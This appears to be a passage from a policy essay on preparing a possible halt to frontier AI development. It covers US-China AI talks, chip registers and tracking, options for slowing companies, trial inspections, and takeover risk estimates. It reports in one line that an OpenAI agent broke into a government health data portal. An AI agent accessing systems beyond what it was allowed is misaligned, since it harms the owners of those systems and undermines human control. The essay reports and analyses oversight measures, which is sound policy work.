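By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had begun some of the work in the first two stages. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover restrictions on chip exports.

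Both governments announced the alert channel after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and said the next round of talks would take place by November. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are only about machines smarter than people.

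An alert channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, the US could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

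On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US-China AI talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

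Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

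The next day Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would require, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had just told the Asia-Pacific summit that he would not allow global regulation to restrain AI, so he may accept bilateral rules that he would refuse from an international body. But a promise of guardrails falls well short of an agreement to tell each other about data centres and training runs.

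Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence. They have few downsides, and even if they never lead to a halt, they could help the two governments handle an accident.

### Finding and registering the chips

With a register of chips and large clusters, a government would know where to send inspectors if it decided on a halt. Each country could start its own without a treaty, though MIRI's timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters. Even without a halt, officials could use the register to catch chip smugglers. Much of the work may already be done, since Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips without government powers.

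Barnett would also try to keep chips in large data centres. Governments could limit sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing over the internet. New chips could report their location at all times and stop working if someone disabled the reporting. A software update might add weaker tracking to existing chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install it, and suggest combining it with essential security fixes.

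Some of Trump's policies could make tracking easier, though that is not his stated reason for them. On 20 November he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would keep more chips where US officials could inspect them. He also said he wanted China to buy only older American chips, but acknowledged that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. This is a problem for Barnett's plan, because export controls keep chip-making in few countries for now but also give China a reason to build factories that other countries can't monitor.

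Preparing openly could itself cause problems. Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips while they still can. A chip register started before anyone proposed a halt would give them less reason to hide what they had.

### Powers to slow or stop American companies

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down almost immediately, with little preparation. Its researchers propose four options.

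| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | They could store up data for later training |
| Shares of compute | Use at least 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | Some safety research also makes models more capable |
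| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1 per cent a month | The estimates depend on assessors, whom companies or officials might pressure |

The government could begin with the pause, replace it with the second or third option once auditors were ready, and later move to the limit on risk. The paper presents these proposals, which were written in about a week, as tentative.

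Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that used the compute set aside for safety to make its models more capable would therefore pay for all of the work and have to share the results with its rivals. The researchers suggest starting with about 5 per cent of compute for safety and raising the share once the rules work.

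The third option is a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait and of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A nine-month wait would also let the public use new models well before companies used them for research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should find this option easier to accept, because if they are right, companies would lose little by waiting.

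The limit on risk would be the most flexible, because companies could move faster whenever they showed that it was safe. But 1 per cent a month is a high limit. Three companies that each ran that risk would together pass 10 per cent, the level at which Scher and colleagues would call a halt, in less than four months, and would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. Its proposers accept that the limit is enormously high compared with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The 1 per cent figure comes from an illustrative example, in which an unrestrained race carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover and the rules cut this to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. The proposers say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment is.

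If the United States halted alone, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. Its estimate is twice MIRI's because it expects Chinese progress to slow without American models and methods to copy.

Some of these rules might need an act of Congress. The Commerce Department has already made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, but ordering one company to suspend its models is different from having the power to stop training at every company. Amodei supports giving the federal government the power to impose a temporary halt. If legislators agreed on the wording before a crisis, officials would have less reason to apply an old law beyond its intended scope.

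The AI Futures Project's researchers disagree about whether the government should slow companies sharply today, but they agree that it should do so around the time when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime they want to try all the options, especially a rule that companies use 5 to 20 per cent of their compute for published safety research. Trying that rule would produce useful research even if no halt followed. Many companies have begun sharing information about risks with the evaluators at METR, which would make outside audits easier to introduce.

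### Verification tools and trial inspections

Building tools that can withstand a hostile government is probably the most expensive preparation. Earlier estimates of the time needed range from less than two years for secure devices attached to existing chips to five years for chips that resist tampering. Barnett proposes that governments direct their own laboratories to do this work, pay universities and private groups to help, or require chip makers to include the tools.

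The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough for domestic rules. Verification tools matter much more between countries. Without them, the United States and China might have to shut down most of their AI chips to reassure each other, and people would lose the use of existing models. Equipment that limits existing chips to inference could let customers keep using those models during a halt. Someone who thinks a halt would be too expensive therefore has a reason to support research on this equipment, even though it would also make a halt more practical.

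Trial inspections would test both the tools and the people using them. A government could start at home by asking a company to hide forbidden training runs in a real data centre while inspectors looked for them. If the company hid ten runs and the inspectors found them all, they could be 95 per cent confident only of catching at least 74 per cent of similar attempts. That is well above the 32 per cent detection rate that deters cheating in Gan's example, but as many as one attempt in four might still succeed. Results from one site would also be weak evidence of how well inspections would work at a military base.

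Next, the United States and China could each let the other inspect one ordinary commercial data centre. They could use existing methods, such as cameras and human inspectors, while engineers worked on better ones. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Still, successful trials don't guarantee a working system, as the unused American and Russian prototypes for checking warheads show.

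The closest thing so far to a trial inspection is the outside review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. It was a useful test of one company's security, but it didn't show whether inspectors could verify a rival country's promises. Companies could use the results of such trials to improve their security, with or without a halt.

### Whether preparation could do harm

Opponents of a halt may worry that governments will use these tools simply because they have them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a halt will turn out to be necessary, and that preparation raises its chance of working from 30 to 70 per cent. Preparation then adds 8 percentage points to the overall chance that a halt is both needed and successful. If it also raises the chance of a halt in the cases where none is needed from 5 to 10 per cent, it adds 4 points to the overall chance of a needless halt. On these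 numbers, preparing makes sense unless a needless halt is more than twice as bad as failing to stop when necessary.

For someone who thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance of needing a halt, preparation is worthwhile only if failing to stop would be at least six times as bad as a needless halt. Most people would probably accept that it would be if failure meant extinction. Bostrom's worry that a halt might become permanent weakens the case for preparing, because a permanent halt would be far worse than a few lost years. But preparation could also make a complete stop less likely, since a government that can't check how companies use their compute may have to shut everything down instead of choosing a milder rule.

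The danger of abuse is harder to dismiss. A president with the power to stop training could use it against a company he disliked, and could look up exactly where its chips were in a register. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race to superintelligence poses a greater danger of authoritarian rule. That may be true, but it doesn't justify giving officials more power than they need. Legislators could choose rules that are harder to abuse, such as a limit on compute instead of a limit on risk, which gives assessors much more room for favouritism. As the AI Futures Project notes, a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, and outsiders can see fairly easily if an official lets one of them break it.

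People who want an immediate halt have the opposite worry, that preparation will replace action. Talks and trials let leaders show concern without stopping anything, and companies can support them while giving up little. OpenAI endorsed the employees' request in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Each month of preparation also gives researchers more time to find better training methods.

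Scher and colleagues reply that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that governments unwilling to sign a treaty can still take smaller steps towards one. But nothing forces them to take the next step. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait for a particular level of AI may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached that level when companies pass it. One remedy would be to write the trigger into law. For example, the nine-month rule could take effect automatically once independent auditors reported that AI was doing most of a company's research, unless Congress voted to stop it. Companies would then dispute the auditors' findings, but they would no longer automatically benefit from delay.
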